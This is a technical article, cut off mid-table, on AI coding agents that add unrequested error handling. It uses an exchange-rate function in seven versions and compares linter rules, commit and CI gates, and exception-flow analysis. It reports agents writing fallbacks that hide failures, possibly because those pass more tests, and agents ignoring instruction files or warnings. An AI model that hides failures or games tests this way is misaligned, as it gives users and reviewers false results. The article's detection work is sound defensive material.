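# Detecting and preventing unrequested error handling in AI-generated code

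## What unrequested error handling is and how common it is

Unrequested error handling is code that catches a failure, or substitutes a value for the missing result, when nothing in the request, the specification or the project's conventions calls for it. Complaints about it mostly concern AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, which take instructions in ordinary language and write and edit a project's files themselves. In a typical case, an agent writes a function that reads a number from a database but returns 0 if the database does not respond. The program keeps running, and the code that called the function receives the same value as if the stored number were 0.

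The database case comes from *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, which adds that a misspelled table name would produce the same silent 0, so testers might not notice the bug until it affected users. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes an agent that must group a wiki's pages by topic with a clustering algorithm. Agents usually add a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the clustering fails. A person testing the clustering may then be judging the alphabetical grouping without knowing it. *Early error handling gives away an agent built the feature*, by a reviewer of thousands of agent changes, describes handlers, fallbacks and logging that agents write before anyone has seen which errors can occur in the software. Columbia DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, and its *9 critical failure patterns of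 coding agents* (2026) lists exception and error handling as one of the nine.

It is unclear why agents add unrequested error handling. Goedecke's best guess is that models learn to write fallbacks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards them for results, because code with a fallback crashes less and passes more tests. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* gives the same explanation with more confidence, but neither piece tests it.

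### Exceptions, handlers and fallbacks

When a Python program tries to open a file that does not exist, Python raises an exception, a signal that the operation failed, and normal execution stops at that line. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* describes what happens next. If the line is inside a `try` block, Python compares the exception's type with the type named after `except` below it. If they match, the code under `except` (the handler) runs, and the program continues after the block. If they do not match, or if there is no `try` block, the exception passes to the function that called this one, then to that function's caller, and so on. If nothing handles the exception, the program ends with an error message and a traceback, a list of the calls that led to the failure.

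In Python, a handler for one exception type also catches all its subtypes. The type `Exception` covers missing files and broken connections, but also mistakes in the code, such as a misspelled variable name. A handler for `Exception` is therefore broad, since it catches failures that its author never thought of. A bare handler, which names no type, catches even more, including the exception Python raises when the user presses Ctrl-C and the one a program raises to quit. The Python documentation advises programmers to name the types they expect and let unexpected exceptions pass through.

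How a handler responds to an exception matters as much as which exceptions it catches. It may log the failure, fix something and retry, or re-raise the exception for the caller to handle. It may also swallow the exception, which means continuing without letting the caller know that anything failed. Swallowing often comes with a fallback, a substitute value or action used when the intended operation fails. Without a handler that swallows the exception, the code fails loudly, meaning that the error reaches the caller or the user.

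### One function in seven versions

Suppose a company keeps its accounts in dollars and stores exchange rates in a JSON file, a text file of names and values. Someone asks an agent to write a function that reads a currency's rate from the file and returns it. A function that does only this takes three lines.

```python
def get_rate(currency):
    with open("rates.json") as f:
        return json.load(f)[currency]
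```

If the file holds no rate for the yen, the lookup in square brackets raises an exception and the caller finds out at once. Agents often write something longer. Version 1 wraps the same lines in a bare handler:

```python
def get_rate(currency):
    try:
        with open("rates.json") as f:
            return json.load(f)[currency]
    except:
        return 1.0
```

Versions 2, 3 and 4 keep the `try` block and change only the handler. Version 2 names the broad type:

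```python
    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

Version 3 writes the traceback to a log, and then returns the same number:

```python
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("no rate for %s", currency)
        return 1.0
```

Version 4 names only the two failures that its author foresaw, a missing file and a missing entry:

```python
    except (FileNotFoundError, KeyError):
        return 1.0
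```

Version 5 has no handler. It looks the currency up with a method that takes a default for missing entries:

```python
def get_rate(currency):
    with open("rates.json") as f:
        return json.load(f).get(currency, 1.0)
```

*Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* counts such defaults, for entries that should always exist, as the same fault as a needless handler. Version 6 goes back to the `try` block of version 1, but its handler catches the exception, adds the name of the currency and raises a new exception with the old one attached:

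```python
    except Exception as err:
        raise RuntimeError(f"no exchange rate for {currency}") from err
```

Version 7 belongs to a different request. Here the specification asks for a batch job that books a list of invoices, records each invoice that fails, and goes on to the next. The job calls the direct three-line function:

```python
failed = []
for invoice in invoices:
    try:
        book(invoice, get_rate(invoice.currency))
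    except Exception as err:
        failed.append((invoice.number, err))
report(failed)
```

The Python documentation uses the same pattern for a run of tests, where a loop collects the exceptions and raises them together at the end. The seven versions behave differently depending on what goes wrong:

| Version | No entry for the yen | File missing | File damaged | Ctrl-C during the call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
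| 1. Bare handler | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 |
| 2. Broad handler | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 | program stops |
| 3. Broad handler with log | logs, returns 1.0 | logs, returns 1.0 | logs, returns 1.0 | program stops |
| 4. Narrow handler | returns 1.0 | returns 1.0 | error | program stops |
| 5. Default in the lookup | returns 1.0 | error | error | program stops |
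| 6. Re-raise with context | error naming the yen | error naming the yen | error naming the yen | program stops |
| 7. Batch loop | records the invoice | records the invoice | records the invoice | program stops |

If one yen is worth 0.0065 dollars, an invoice for 10,000 yen should be entered in the accounts as 10,000 × 0.0065 = 65 dollars. If the yen is missing from the file, versions 1 to 5 all use a rate of 1.0, and the company records 10,000 dollars, about 154 times too much. An accountant might well notice that error. The error is harder to notice with a currency worth 1.08 dollars, because an invoice for 10,000 units is recorded as 10,000 dollars instead of 10,800, and the wrong figure looks ordinary. The log entry in version 3 helps only if somebody reads the log before the accounts go out.

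Swallowing an exception also disables error handling elsewhere in the program. If the batch loop in version 7 called version 2 of the function instead of the direct version, no exception would reach the loop when the yen was missing. The list of failed invoices would stay empty, and the job would report no failures even though an amount was wrong.

### Why tools look for substitutes

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the request as well as the code. If the request had been "return the rate, or 1.0 if the file has no entry for the currency", version 5 would be correct and version 6 would be a bug. Version 7 is correct only because its specification requires the job to continue after a bad invoice. Under the original wording, version 6 is also unrequested, strictly speaking, because nobody asked for the extra context, but it hides nothing from the caller. The faults worth catching are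 those where the code hides a failure without being asked to.

Most tools have no access to the request that led to the code. A linter, which checks source code against fixed rules without running it, receives only the file. It has to look for features that tend to accompany unrequested handling, chiefly breadth (how general a type the handler catches) and emptiness (whether the handler does anything). It is reasonable to check for these, since such handlers can cause problems. The documentation for *broad-exception-caught / W0718*, a rule in the widely used Python linter Pylint, gives the example of a program that catches every error when loading an optional module, which hides the message telling the user which system component to install. Pylint's *bare-except / W0702* adds that a bare handler makes a program harder to interrupt. Still, breadth and emptiness don't establish whether a handler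 was unrequested, because that depends on what somebody wanted.

Two measures show how well a substitute works. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports. If versions 1 to 5 count as faults and versions 6 and 7 as correct, a simple check that reports every handler that names no type or names `Exception` would report versions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Three of those five reports are real faults, so its precision is 60%. It finds three of the five faults, missing the narrow handler and the default in the lookup, so its recall is also 60%. If the check ignores handlers that raise the exception again, it no longer reports version 6, and its precision rises to 75% (three of four) with recall unchanged. A check for empty handlers would have zero recall because every handler in the seven versions does something.

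These percentages come from seven hand-picked snippets. In a real project, precision depends on the mix of code. If a project had ten functions like version 2 and thirty requested loops like version 7, the improved check would flag all forty but be right about only ten. Its precision would be 25%, while its recall would still be 100%.

### How often agents write it

Counts of the problem across many projects rely on the same substitutes. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, using commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) from GitHub, the main public host of source code. They treated a commit as an AI's work only when its metadata contained an explicit trace, such as an agent's account name, its email address or a line crediting it as co-author. They included only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity,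 which left 302,579 commits by five assistants in 6,299 repositories. Most were by Claude (138,249) and GitHub Copilot (118,012), and the rest were by Cursor, Devin and Gemini.

The researchers ran static analysis tools on the affected files before and after each commit. They used Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security problems in all three languages. They excluded tests, documentation and generated files. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and was on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 introduced issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, meaning code that works but is hard to maintain or debug. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue.

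Broad exception handling was the most common type of issue, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python. The next most common, unused variables in JavaScript and TypeScript, had 28,272. The overall and Python counts for broad exception handling are identical, so the figure excludes any `catch` blocks the agents wrote in JavaScript or TypeScript. The cases average about 14 per hundred commits, but nine in ten commits introduced no issues, so those with broad handlers must average at least about one and a half each.

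One of the cases closely resembles the exchange-rate function. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code to load a JSON file and wrapped it in a bare exception handler containing only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, so the program would not report a damaged file. A commit responding to review comments fixed the handler within hours.

Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 of the introduced issues and found that 105,364 of them, or 22.7%, were still in the newest version of their repositories. Among issues more than nine months old, the share was almost the same, at 22.8%. These figures cover issues of every kind, and the researchers do not give a separate one for broad handlers. Developers did not fix all of the other 77%, since an issue also counts as gone when a project deletes or rewrites the file containing it.

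To check the tools, two of the researchers reviewed 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. The sample covered all kinds of issue, and at a share of 8.5%, only about eight of the 99 would have been broad handlers, too few to estimate the precision of that rule. The researchers counted an issue as real if it was not a false positive of the analysis tool, and they did not check what the user had asked the agent to do. They also report a recall of 100%, but they drew the sample from issues the tools had already reported, so it could not include any faults the tools had missed.

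The count also has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a set of purely human commits is hard to assemble, and a contaminated one could bias the result. Their data do allow a comparison between the code smells that agents fixed (439,817) and those they introduced (432,748). The small surplus of fixes is weak evidence of a net improvement, because an introduced smell had to be on a changed line to count, while a fixed one only had to disappear from the file. Still, 41,374 can't be read as the net growth in broad handlers, because some of the fixes may have removed broad handlers that people wrote.

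Studies have compared AI-generated code with human code, but mostly for other faults. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Pylint reported 429,247 issues in 285,249 Python functions written by people, 185,110 in ChatGPT's versions of the same functions and 574,916 in those by Qwen, an open model. About 47% of the issues in the human code were violations of a single rule against using parts of an object marked as internal, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. Broad handlers are not among the most frequent warnings the study names for people or for any of the models. However, the ChatGPT code dates from April 2023, and all the models wrote single functions from a short description, a very different task from an agent's work on a whole application. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) extends the comparison to C with the same three model families.

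Studies of real repositories tend to find small differences between AI-written and human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched AI-written code with older human code from the same projects and found only small differences on more than 50 code measures. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) paired 2,645 changes by agents to cloud configuration files with human changes from the same repository and period. It found that 10.4% of the agents' changes introduced a smell, compared with 10.3% of the human ones. Without the human baseline, the agents' rate would have looked like a problem specific to agents. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which is closer to the topic of error handling, compared 955 AI-attributed files with 955 human ones. It reports 0.435 serious findings per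 AI-attributed file and 0.242 per human file, but its checks cover much more than broad handlers.

The evidence makes it very likely that agents write many broad handlers, at least in Python. It is much less certain that they write more of them than people do, and no study has yet counted the unrequested ones separately from those that somebody wanted. Agents also leave out error handling that code needs. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined the scripts that assemble a program from its source code and found 364 smells that AI-written changes had introduced, 63 of them a lack of error handling. An agent that wrote fewer handlers everywhere would make those scripts worse.

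## The case for blocking it with linter rules

A developer who keeps finding broad handlers in an agent's code can tell it to stop, usually by adding a line to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the project instruction files that agents read when they start work. Supporters of linter rules think this is too weak. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, argues that agents follow instructions inconsistently, so projects need deterministic guardrails, meaning checks whose result depends only on the code. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, reports that editing AGENTS.md did not change how his agents behaved. In *Don't rely on instructions; use Agent Hooks to enforce guardrails*, bitbytebit promises "a deterministic check that will work 100% of the time".

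The argument for linter rules is that they work even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. An agent may stop following an instruction during a long session, or treat it as irrelevant to the task. A linter is a separate program that applies the same rules to every file, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A linter is also fast and cheap to run. On the PyPI page for Ruff, a fast Python linter, one developer reports that it scans a whole repository in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for an older tool. CodSpeed's *Expand the default rule set*, a set of speed measurements for Ruff, puts the time to parse one file of the NumPy library at just under a millisecond. A language model would take seconds to review the same file and cost money each time.

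Liu and colleagues' count of AI-written commits gives this view some support. If the projects had run the same Pylint rule before accepting the commits, they would have seen the reports of broad handlers in time to act, though some of those handlers may not have deserved to be blocked.

### How a rule reads code

A linter begins by parsing a file into a syntax tree, in which every statement is a node and its parts sit underneath. Version 2 of the exchange-rate function, which returns 1.0 after any `Exception`, contains this tree:

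```
Try
├─ body
│   └─ With (opens the file and returns the rate)
└─ handlers
    └─ ExceptHandler
        ├─ type: Name "Exception"
        └─ body
            └─ Return
                └─ Constant 1.0
```

A rule describes a pattern of nodes, and the linter reports each place where the pattern occurs. The pattern for a bare handler is an `ExceptHandler` node with no type. Python's standard library includes a parser, so a working version of the rule takes only a few lines:

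```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(open("rates.py").read())
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler) and node.type is None:
        print(f"line {node.lineno}: bare handler")
```

Because the rule works on the syntax tree, the word "except" in a comment does not trigger it, and the layout of the code makes no difference. The tree shows that the handler returns the constant 1.0, but not that 1.0 could pass for a real exchange rate or that somebody's accounts depend on it. A rule that looks for `except` clauses will also miss other constructions with the same effect, such as `with contextlib.suppress(Exception):`, which ignores every ordinary exception in a block of Python code.

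### The Python rules

Ruff reimplements rules from many older linters, so its rule codes have different prefixes. Pylint's two relevant rules are W0702 for bare handlers and W0718 for broad ones. Older configurations and articles refer to W0718 as W0703. Pylint's *broad-except / W0703* describes the rule's target as a handler "possibly burying unrelated errors".

| Rule | What it reports | What it leaves alone | On by default |
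| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E722 (Ruff) | handler that names no type | handler containing a plain `raise` | yes |
| BLE001 (Ruff) | handler for `Exception` or `BaseException` | handler that re-raises or logs the traceback | yes, since version 0.16 |
| S110 (Ruff) | bare or broad handler containing only `pass` | narrow handlers, unless configured otherwise | not before 0.16 |
| S112 (Ruff) | bare or broad handler containing only `continue` | narrow handlers, unless configured otherwise | not before 0.16 |
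| W0702 (Pylint) | handler that names no type | handler that raises | yes |
| W0718 (Pylint) | handler for `Exception` or `BaseException` | handler that raises | yes |

The first two rules do not overlap. Kitaev notes in *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None* that BLE001's documentation used to claim that the rule caught bare handlers, although it never did. A project that turns on only BLE001 will therefore miss version 1. BLE001 also missed `Exception` in a list of types, as in `except (ValueError, Exception)`, until Astral's *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples* fixed this in 2025.

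In July 2026, Astral's *Ruff v0.16.0* raised the number of default rules from 59 to 413. The old defaults included E722 but not BLE001, so Ruff warned new users about version 1 but not version 2. When Willison (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, ran the new defaults on his own projects, BLE001 fired. E722 is still on, since Astral's *Release Notes* (2026) do not list it among the dropped defaults.

The default rules may change again. Astral's *pypi ruff 0.16.5* (2026), from late August, records another revision to them in preview, the mode where Astral tests changes before they become standard. A project that depends on any of these rules, particularly S110 and S112, is safer enabling them explicitly in its own configuration.

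Ruff also has a family of rules with the prefix TRY, which mostly concern the style of exception code:

- TRY203 reports a handler that does nothing except re-raise. Such a handler is often unrequested, but it hides nothing.
- TRY300 reports a `return` at the end of a `try` block that could move to an `else` clause, where the handler would not cover it.
- TRY400 reports `logging.error` inside a handler and recommends `logging.exception`, which records the traceback.
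- TRY003 reports long error messages written at the point where the code raises the exception. It would report version 6, the version that re-raises with the name of the missing currency.

None of the four would report versions 1 to 5. Astral put TRY300 in the larger default set but removed it before the release. Astral's *Drop a few rules from the preview default set* explains that the rule was more pedantic than expected and that some people prefer the style it reports.

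### What the exemption for logging lets through

The documentation in Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* confirms that the rule ignores handlers that re-raise the exception, and also handlers that log it with its traceback. The reason it gives for the second exemption is that logging is a common way of passing exception traces on. The exemption means that a single word can decide whether Ruff reports a handler:

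```python
    except Exception:
        logging.error("no rate for %s", currency)      # BLE001 reports this
        return 1.0

    except Exception:
        logging.exception("no rate for %s", currency)  # BLE001 does not
        return 1.0
```

The second handler is version 3. It leaves a better record than the first, but both put the wrong amount in the accounts.

The exemption has grown. Astral's *Change BLE001 to permit logging.critical(..., exc_info=True)* extended it to messages at the most severe level, and version 0.16 added Python's other logging methods. That appears to include `logging.debug`, whose messages Python discards unless the program has lowered its logging threshold. If it does, a handler that only calls `logging.debug` could escape the rule without leaving any record.

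The exemption makes sense for a worker loop that takes jobs from a queue. Such a loop should often log a failed job with its traceback and go on to the next, and BLE001 would report it without the exemption. But the rule can't distinguish that loop from version 3, which also logs the exception and continues, but then gives its caller a made-up result.

Ruff's own messages also encourage programmers to log exceptions. According to Astral's *Rules*, S110 flags an empty handler with the message "try-except-pass detected, consider logging the exception". If an agent follows this advice in a broad handler and logs the traceback, neither S110 nor BLE001 flags the handler, but the failure still isn't reported to the caller.

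Pylint has no such exemption, so W0718 reports version 3. LintMyAI's *no-fake-error-handling*, a JavaScript rule aimed at AI-written code, goes further and reports any `catch` that only logs the error. According to its documentation, logging alone does not signal the failure to the caller.

### The rules against the seven versions

| Version | E722 | BLE001 | S110, S112 | W0702 | W0718 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
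| 1. Bare handler | reported | – | – | reported | – |
| 2. Broad handler | – | reported | – | – | reported |
| 3. Broad handler with log | – | – | – | – | reported |
| 4. Narrow handler | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Default in the lookup | – | – | – | – | – |
| 6. Re-raise with context | – | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Batch loop (correct) | – | reported | – | – | reported |

The four Ruff rules together report versions 1, 2 and 7. Two of those three are among the five faults, so precision is 67% and recall is 40%. Pylint also reports version 3, which gives it 75% precision and 60% recall, the same as the earlier check that ignored re-raising handlers. S110 and S112 report nothing because none of the handlers is empty. They would catch code like the ArchiveBox handler, but E722 would report that too.

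None of these rules flags version 4 or 5. Version 5 has no handler to report, and version 4 follows the usual advice to name the expected exceptions. Pylint's own example of correct code catches `ZeroDivisionError` and does nothing. This is better than a broad handler because it doesn't hide a misspelled variable name, but it still hides a division by zero. An agent told to fix version 2 can produce version 4, which passes all of these checks and still returns 1.0 for the yen.

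Version 7, by contrast, does what its specification asks, but BLE001 flags it because the rule does not treat a list of failures as logging. The developer can add a harmless call to `logging.exception` or suppress the warning with a comment on that line. Pylint would still warn after the logging call, so the developer would have to use a comment or narrow the handler. A narrower handler would let an unforeseen error in one invoice stop the whole batch.

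Willison's projects contain a less clear-cut case. In one test file, a helper function runs a query against SQLite, a small database engine, and returns `True` if the query works and `False` if anything goes wrong. BLE001 flagged the handler. The function seems to exist to check whether the query works, so returning `False` is a sensible response to a database error. But a misspelled variable in the same block would also produce `False`, so the warning is justified. Catching only the database's own error type would fix the problem without changing the function's purpose.

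### A common mistake about Ctrl-C

BLE001's documentation warns that overly broad handlers may catch `KeyboardInterrupt` or `SystemExit`, the exceptions for Ctrl-C and for quitting the program. This is true of `except BaseException` and of bare handlers. It is not true of `except Exception`, the form that BLE001 most often meets. The two exceptions belong to a separate branch of Python's family of exception types, shown here in part:

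```
BaseException
├─ KeyboardInterrupt
├─ SystemExit
└─ Exception
    ├─ OSError
    │   └─ FileNotFoundError
    ├─ LookupError
    │   └─ KeyError
    └─ NameError (includes misspelled variables)
```

`KeyboardInterrupt` and `SystemExit` do not inherit from `Exception`, so `except Exception` does not catch them. Astral's *bare-except (E722)* describes this correctly and recommends `Exception` to anyone who needs to catch an unknown error. Sourcery's *Do Not Use Bare Except*, the documentation for a tool that suggests code improvements, recommends the same replacement.

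That replacement turns version 1 into version 2. Ctrl-C works again, but the function still returns 1.0 when the lookup fails. Under Ruff's old defaults, the change also removed the only warning.

### Other languages

In JavaScript and TypeScript, a `catch` clause cannot name an exception type, so every `catch` is broad and a rule against broad catches would report all of them. The standard rules in ESLint, the main JavaScript linter, check for other features. `no-empty` reports empty blocks, including empty `catch` blocks, but accepts one that contains a comment. `no-useless-catch` reports a `catch` that only rethrows the same error, which is clutter rather than a hidden failure. `preserve-caught-error` reports a `catch` that throws a new error without attaching the original as its cause. All three are in ESLint 10's recommended set, but none reports a `catch` that returns a fixed value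 such as 1.0.

Java's exceptions have types, so its tools can check for `catch` blocks that are too broad as well as ones that are empty. PMD has `AvoidCatchingGenericException` and `EmptyCatchBlock`, while Checkstyle has `IllegalCatch` and its own rule for empty blocks. SpotBugs analyses compiled code and can be more selective, with a `REC_CATCH_EXCEPTION` pattern that looks for code that catches `Exception` when nothing in the `try` block declares that it throws `Exception`. In C#, Microsoft's rule CA1031 reports general `catch` clauses that do not rethrow, but it is off by default.

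Go handles most failures without exceptions. A function that can fail returns an error as an extra value, and the caller is supposed to check it. The tool errcheck reports calls whose error the caller doesn't check. If the caller checks the error and then returns 1.0, errcheck reports nothing, so it also misses Go's equivalent of version 2.

### Where to run the check

A linter rule has no effect until something runs it and acts on the result. The earliest place to run it is the programmer's editor, which can underline a broad exception handler as soon as it appears. This helps people, but an agent that edits files directly may never see the underlining.

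For agents, the equivalent is a hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. Sitnik and Turner (2026), in *Stop writing rules in AGENTS.md*, recommend hooks over written instructions because they find them faster and more reliable. They install nano-staged, a small program that runs linters only on changed files, list the linter for each file type, and add a hook to Claude Code's settings. If the linter finds a problem, the hook can pass the message back to the model while it is still working on that code. Rules about handlers suit such an early check because a bare handler breaks the rule as soon as it is written, whereas an import can look unused until the agent writes the code that needs it.

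The next opportunity to block the code is at the commit. Git, the program that records a project's history, can run a script called a pre-commit hook and refuse the commit if the script fails. The hook applies to code written by people or by any agent. However, it runs on the developer's own machine, and anyone can skip it by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command.

A shared server closes that gap. In continuous integration (CI), the server checks every proposed change, and the project can refuse to merge any change that fails. Richardson's platform uses a Git hook first, then checks on GitHub's servers, then review. Checks that run before the server's still save time, because an agent can repair a handler with less work while it is still working on the function than after it has moved on.

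At each of these points, the rule has to block the change, not just warn. Understanding Data's *Pre-Commit Integration Tests* says that agents see warnings, decide they are not critical and commit anyway. It advises setting every rule that matters to "error" and deleting the rest. ESLint rules can be set to either "warn" or "error", and warnings alone do not make its command fail. Ruff's command fails on any finding by default.

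For the exchange-rate project, a configuration might look like this:

```toml
[tool.ruff]
required-version = "==0.16.5"
force-exclude = true

[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["E722", "BLE001", "S110", "S112"]
```

Astral's *Settings* explains the first two options. With `required-version`, Ruff stops with an error if a developer or server has a different version installed. With `force-exclude`, Ruff skips excluded files even when a commit hook passes them by name, as the hook manager pre-commit does. The last line turns on the four rules regardless of Ruff's defaults.

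Pinning the linter's version matters because a linter gives consistent results on the same code only while its version stays the same. Willison had not pinned Ruff, so his servers picked up the new release automatically. He learned of the new defaults when his CI jobs started failing on code that had passed before.

### When the gate itself goes wrong

A gate is software and can have bugs. Meiklejohn describes one that went through seven cycles of failure and repair, with three more faults appearing in a single pull request (a proposed set of changes) while he was writing. His gate required a proof file, which a script regenerated before each push to the server. At first, an out-of-date proof could reach the server while the checks on the developer's machine looked clean. A patch then made the script reject any push that left uncommitted changes. But regenerating the proof created an uncommitted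 change, so every push failed, including any that would have fixed the gate.

A linter gate can be much simpler than that. A pre-commit hook can consist of the single command `ruff check .`, which fails and blocks the commit if Ruff finds a problem or is missing. A more elaborate script might skip the check when Ruff is missing, but that would itself be an unrequested fallback, since the commit would go through and nobody would know that the check had not run.

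Another difficulty is that old code may already break the rules. When Willison ran the new defaults on sqlite-utils, one of his larger projects, Ruff found 1,618 problems. It fixed 1,538 automatically and left 80, including the `return False` handler. He gave those to coding agents, and extensive test suites made the upgrade fairly safe. A project without such tests might not want an agent to rewrite dozens of old handlers at once, but if it turns on the gate without dealing with them, every commit will fail.

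The usual solution is a baseline, a record of existing findings that the gate ignores so it blocks only new ones. Ruff 0.16 can create one with `--add-ignore`, which writes a suppression comment beside each current finding. ESLint can keep a similar record in a separate file. Another method is to check only the lines a commit changes, much as Liu and colleagues did when they counted new issues.

A baseline lets a team start blocking new handlers immediately, but it also hides the old ones, including any that are real faults. If version 2 was in the accounts program before the baseline, it will still return 1.0 for the yen, now with a comment that suppresses Ruff's warning. Somebody still has to review the old findings. Ruff's method marks each one with a comment, so the reviewer can search for them.

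## The case for analysing what happens after the catch

Debian's *try_except_pass.py*, a file of examples for the Python security checker Bandit, includes a `try` block that sets `a = 1` and a bare handler that sets `a = 2`. A comment above the code labels it "good". Bandit's rule reports handlers that do nothing, so it doesn't report this one. But this handler replaces the intended value with a different one, as versions 1 to 4 of the exchange-rate function do.

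Supporters of deeper analysis think a check should concentrate on what happens after an exception is caught. Parris uses the term "failure truthfulness" to mean that a program's output accurately reflects whether the program succeeded or failed. To check for this, a tool has to examine the handler's body, its return value and the exceptions that can reach it.

A short static analysis rule can find an error handler that returns a constant, but deciding whether the handler is wrong is harder. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives the example of a permission check that catches `Exception` and returns "deny", so the caller can't tell an error from a real refusal. The paper says that linters and security scanners can't detect such faults. That goes too far, because a simple rule could flag this handler. However, the designers may have wanted the check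 to refuse access when something breaks.

### Working out which exceptions can reach a handler

The line `except Exception` doesn't show whether the code above it can fail in one way or in a dozen. Exception-flow analysis tries to work this out from the function calls inside the `try` block. de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis*, describe a tool that does this for Java and C#:

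1. It finds each handler and its `try` block, and lists the calls in that block.
2. It follows each call into the function's own code, then into the functions which that code calls, and so on. The resulting map is called a call graph.
3. At each function it collects possible exceptions from four sources: statements that raise one, exceptions listed in the function's declaration (Java only), comments in the source code, and the documentation of outside libraries.
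4. It compares each exception with the type the handler names. The handler may name that exact type or a more general one. If it names neither, the exception passes to the caller.

Doing this by hand for version 2 of the exchange-rate function gives at least five possible exceptions:

```
try block in get_rate
├─ open("rates.json")   FileNotFoundError, PermissionError
├─ json.load(f)         JSONDecodeError (damaged file)
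└─ lookup [currency]    KeyError (no entry for the currency)
                        TypeError (the file holds a list)

except Exception        catches all five and returns 1.0
```

A tool with this information could give a more useful warning than "broad handler". It could report that a damaged file and a missing currency both produce a rate of 1.0, and that version 4, which names `FileNotFoundError` and `KeyError`, does not catch the other three.

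de Pádua and Shang ran their tool on 16 open-source projects. The median `try` block could raise four types of exception in C# and two in Java, and one method in the Eclipse compiler could raise 33. Most of the handlers' catches were by a more general type. About 22% of the possible exceptions could come from more than one method, which can matter even when a handler names the exact type. Their example is a missing file. If it is an input file, the user may have mistyped the name, but if it is the program's configuration file, the fault is critical. A single handler for `FileNotFoundException` treats both the same way.

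The tool can miss exceptions because it relies on documentation, which may be wrong or out of date. It can also miss them when a call could go to any of several related classes, because it checks only the parent class's method to avoid listing exceptions that could never occur.

An analysis can also lose precision by merging separate calls to the same function. *Pushdown Exception-Flow Analysis of Object-Oriented Programs* (2013) gives an example with two calls, where merging them makes an exception from the second appear able to reach the handler for the first. The paper also describes a circular problem, in which ruling out an exception depends on which values the variables can hold, and working out those values depends on which exceptions can interrupt the code.

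### Why Python makes this hard

Java helps such a tool because variables have declared types, which narrow down the functions a call can reach, and a method must declare many of the exceptions it can throw. Python requires neither declaration. In `json.load(f)[currency]`, a failed lookup raises a `KeyError` if the file holds named values and a `TypeError` if it holds a list, and the code doesn't show which to expect.

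In *PyFlow*, Gu, Yan and Yao (2026) present a framework for tracking data through Python programs. They explain that Python's call graphs are imprecise because the same variable can refer to objects of unrelated types. Their framework therefore treats every call as a possible source of exceptions. This assumption is safe for tracking data but of little use for assessing handlers, because almost every `try` block contains a call, so almost every handler would appear to have something to catch.

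Reporting every exception that might occur would also produce too many warnings. *Path-sensitive Type Analysis with Backward Analysis for Quality Assurance* (2023), which tested a way of finding type errors in Python, left `KeyError`, `IndexError` and `ValueError` out of its results, partly because a cautious analysis reports many potential errors of these kinds that it cannot rule out. These are the exceptions that matter most in the exchange-rate function. A missing yen raises a `KeyError`, and a damaged JSON file raises a kind of `ValueError`.

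Gu and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how well tools can analyse Python code across functions. They ran nine tools on 108 known security flaws from 62 real projects, and PyFlow found the most, 48.1%. The task was to track untrusted data, so the figure doesn't apply directly to tracking exceptions.

### Two kinds of query on the seven versions

CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. GitHub's *Empty except* query looks for handlers that ignore an exception. In its example, a program tries to drop its special privileges, fails, ignores the error with `pass` and keeps running with them. The handler catches a specific type, `SecurityError`, so the query covers empty handlers for specific exceptions, which Ruff's S110 ignores by default. GitHub labels the query's precision "high" without giving a figure, and includes it in the security-and-quality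 suite, which a project has to select.

Like S110, the query would find none of the seven versions. GitHub's *Except block handles ‘BaseException’* describes a companion query for handlers that catch `BaseException`. A bare handler catches it implicitly, so this query should report version 1. CodeQL can analyse much more than empty blocks, but somebody has to write a query for each additional check.

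A rule for "catch, then return a constant" is easier to write in Semgrep, which matches patterns that look like the code itself. Semgrep has public rule packs, which *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) included in a test of nine free tools on planted defects, and it also accepts a project's own rules:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: catch-then-return-constant
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This handler returns a fixed value after a failure.
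    patterns:
      - pattern-either:
          - pattern: |
              try:
                  ...
              except:
                  ...
                  return $VALUE
          - pattern: |
              try:
                  ...
              except $ERROR:
                  ...
                  return $VALUE
          - pattern: |
              try:
                  ...
              except $ERROR as $NAME:
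                  ...
                  return $VALUE
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $VALUE
          regex: '^(None|True|False|-?[0-9.]+|"[^"]*")$'
```

The three dots match any statements, including none. `$ERROR` matches any exception type, and the last lines require `$VALUE` to be a fixed number, a string, `True`, `False` or `None`. The rule should give these results:

| Version | CodeQL, empty handler | CodeQL, `BaseException` | Semgrep, returns a constant |
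| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Bare handler | – | reported | reported |
| 2. Broad handler | – | – | reported |
| 3. Broad handler with log | – | – | reported |
| 4. Narrow handler | – | – | reported |
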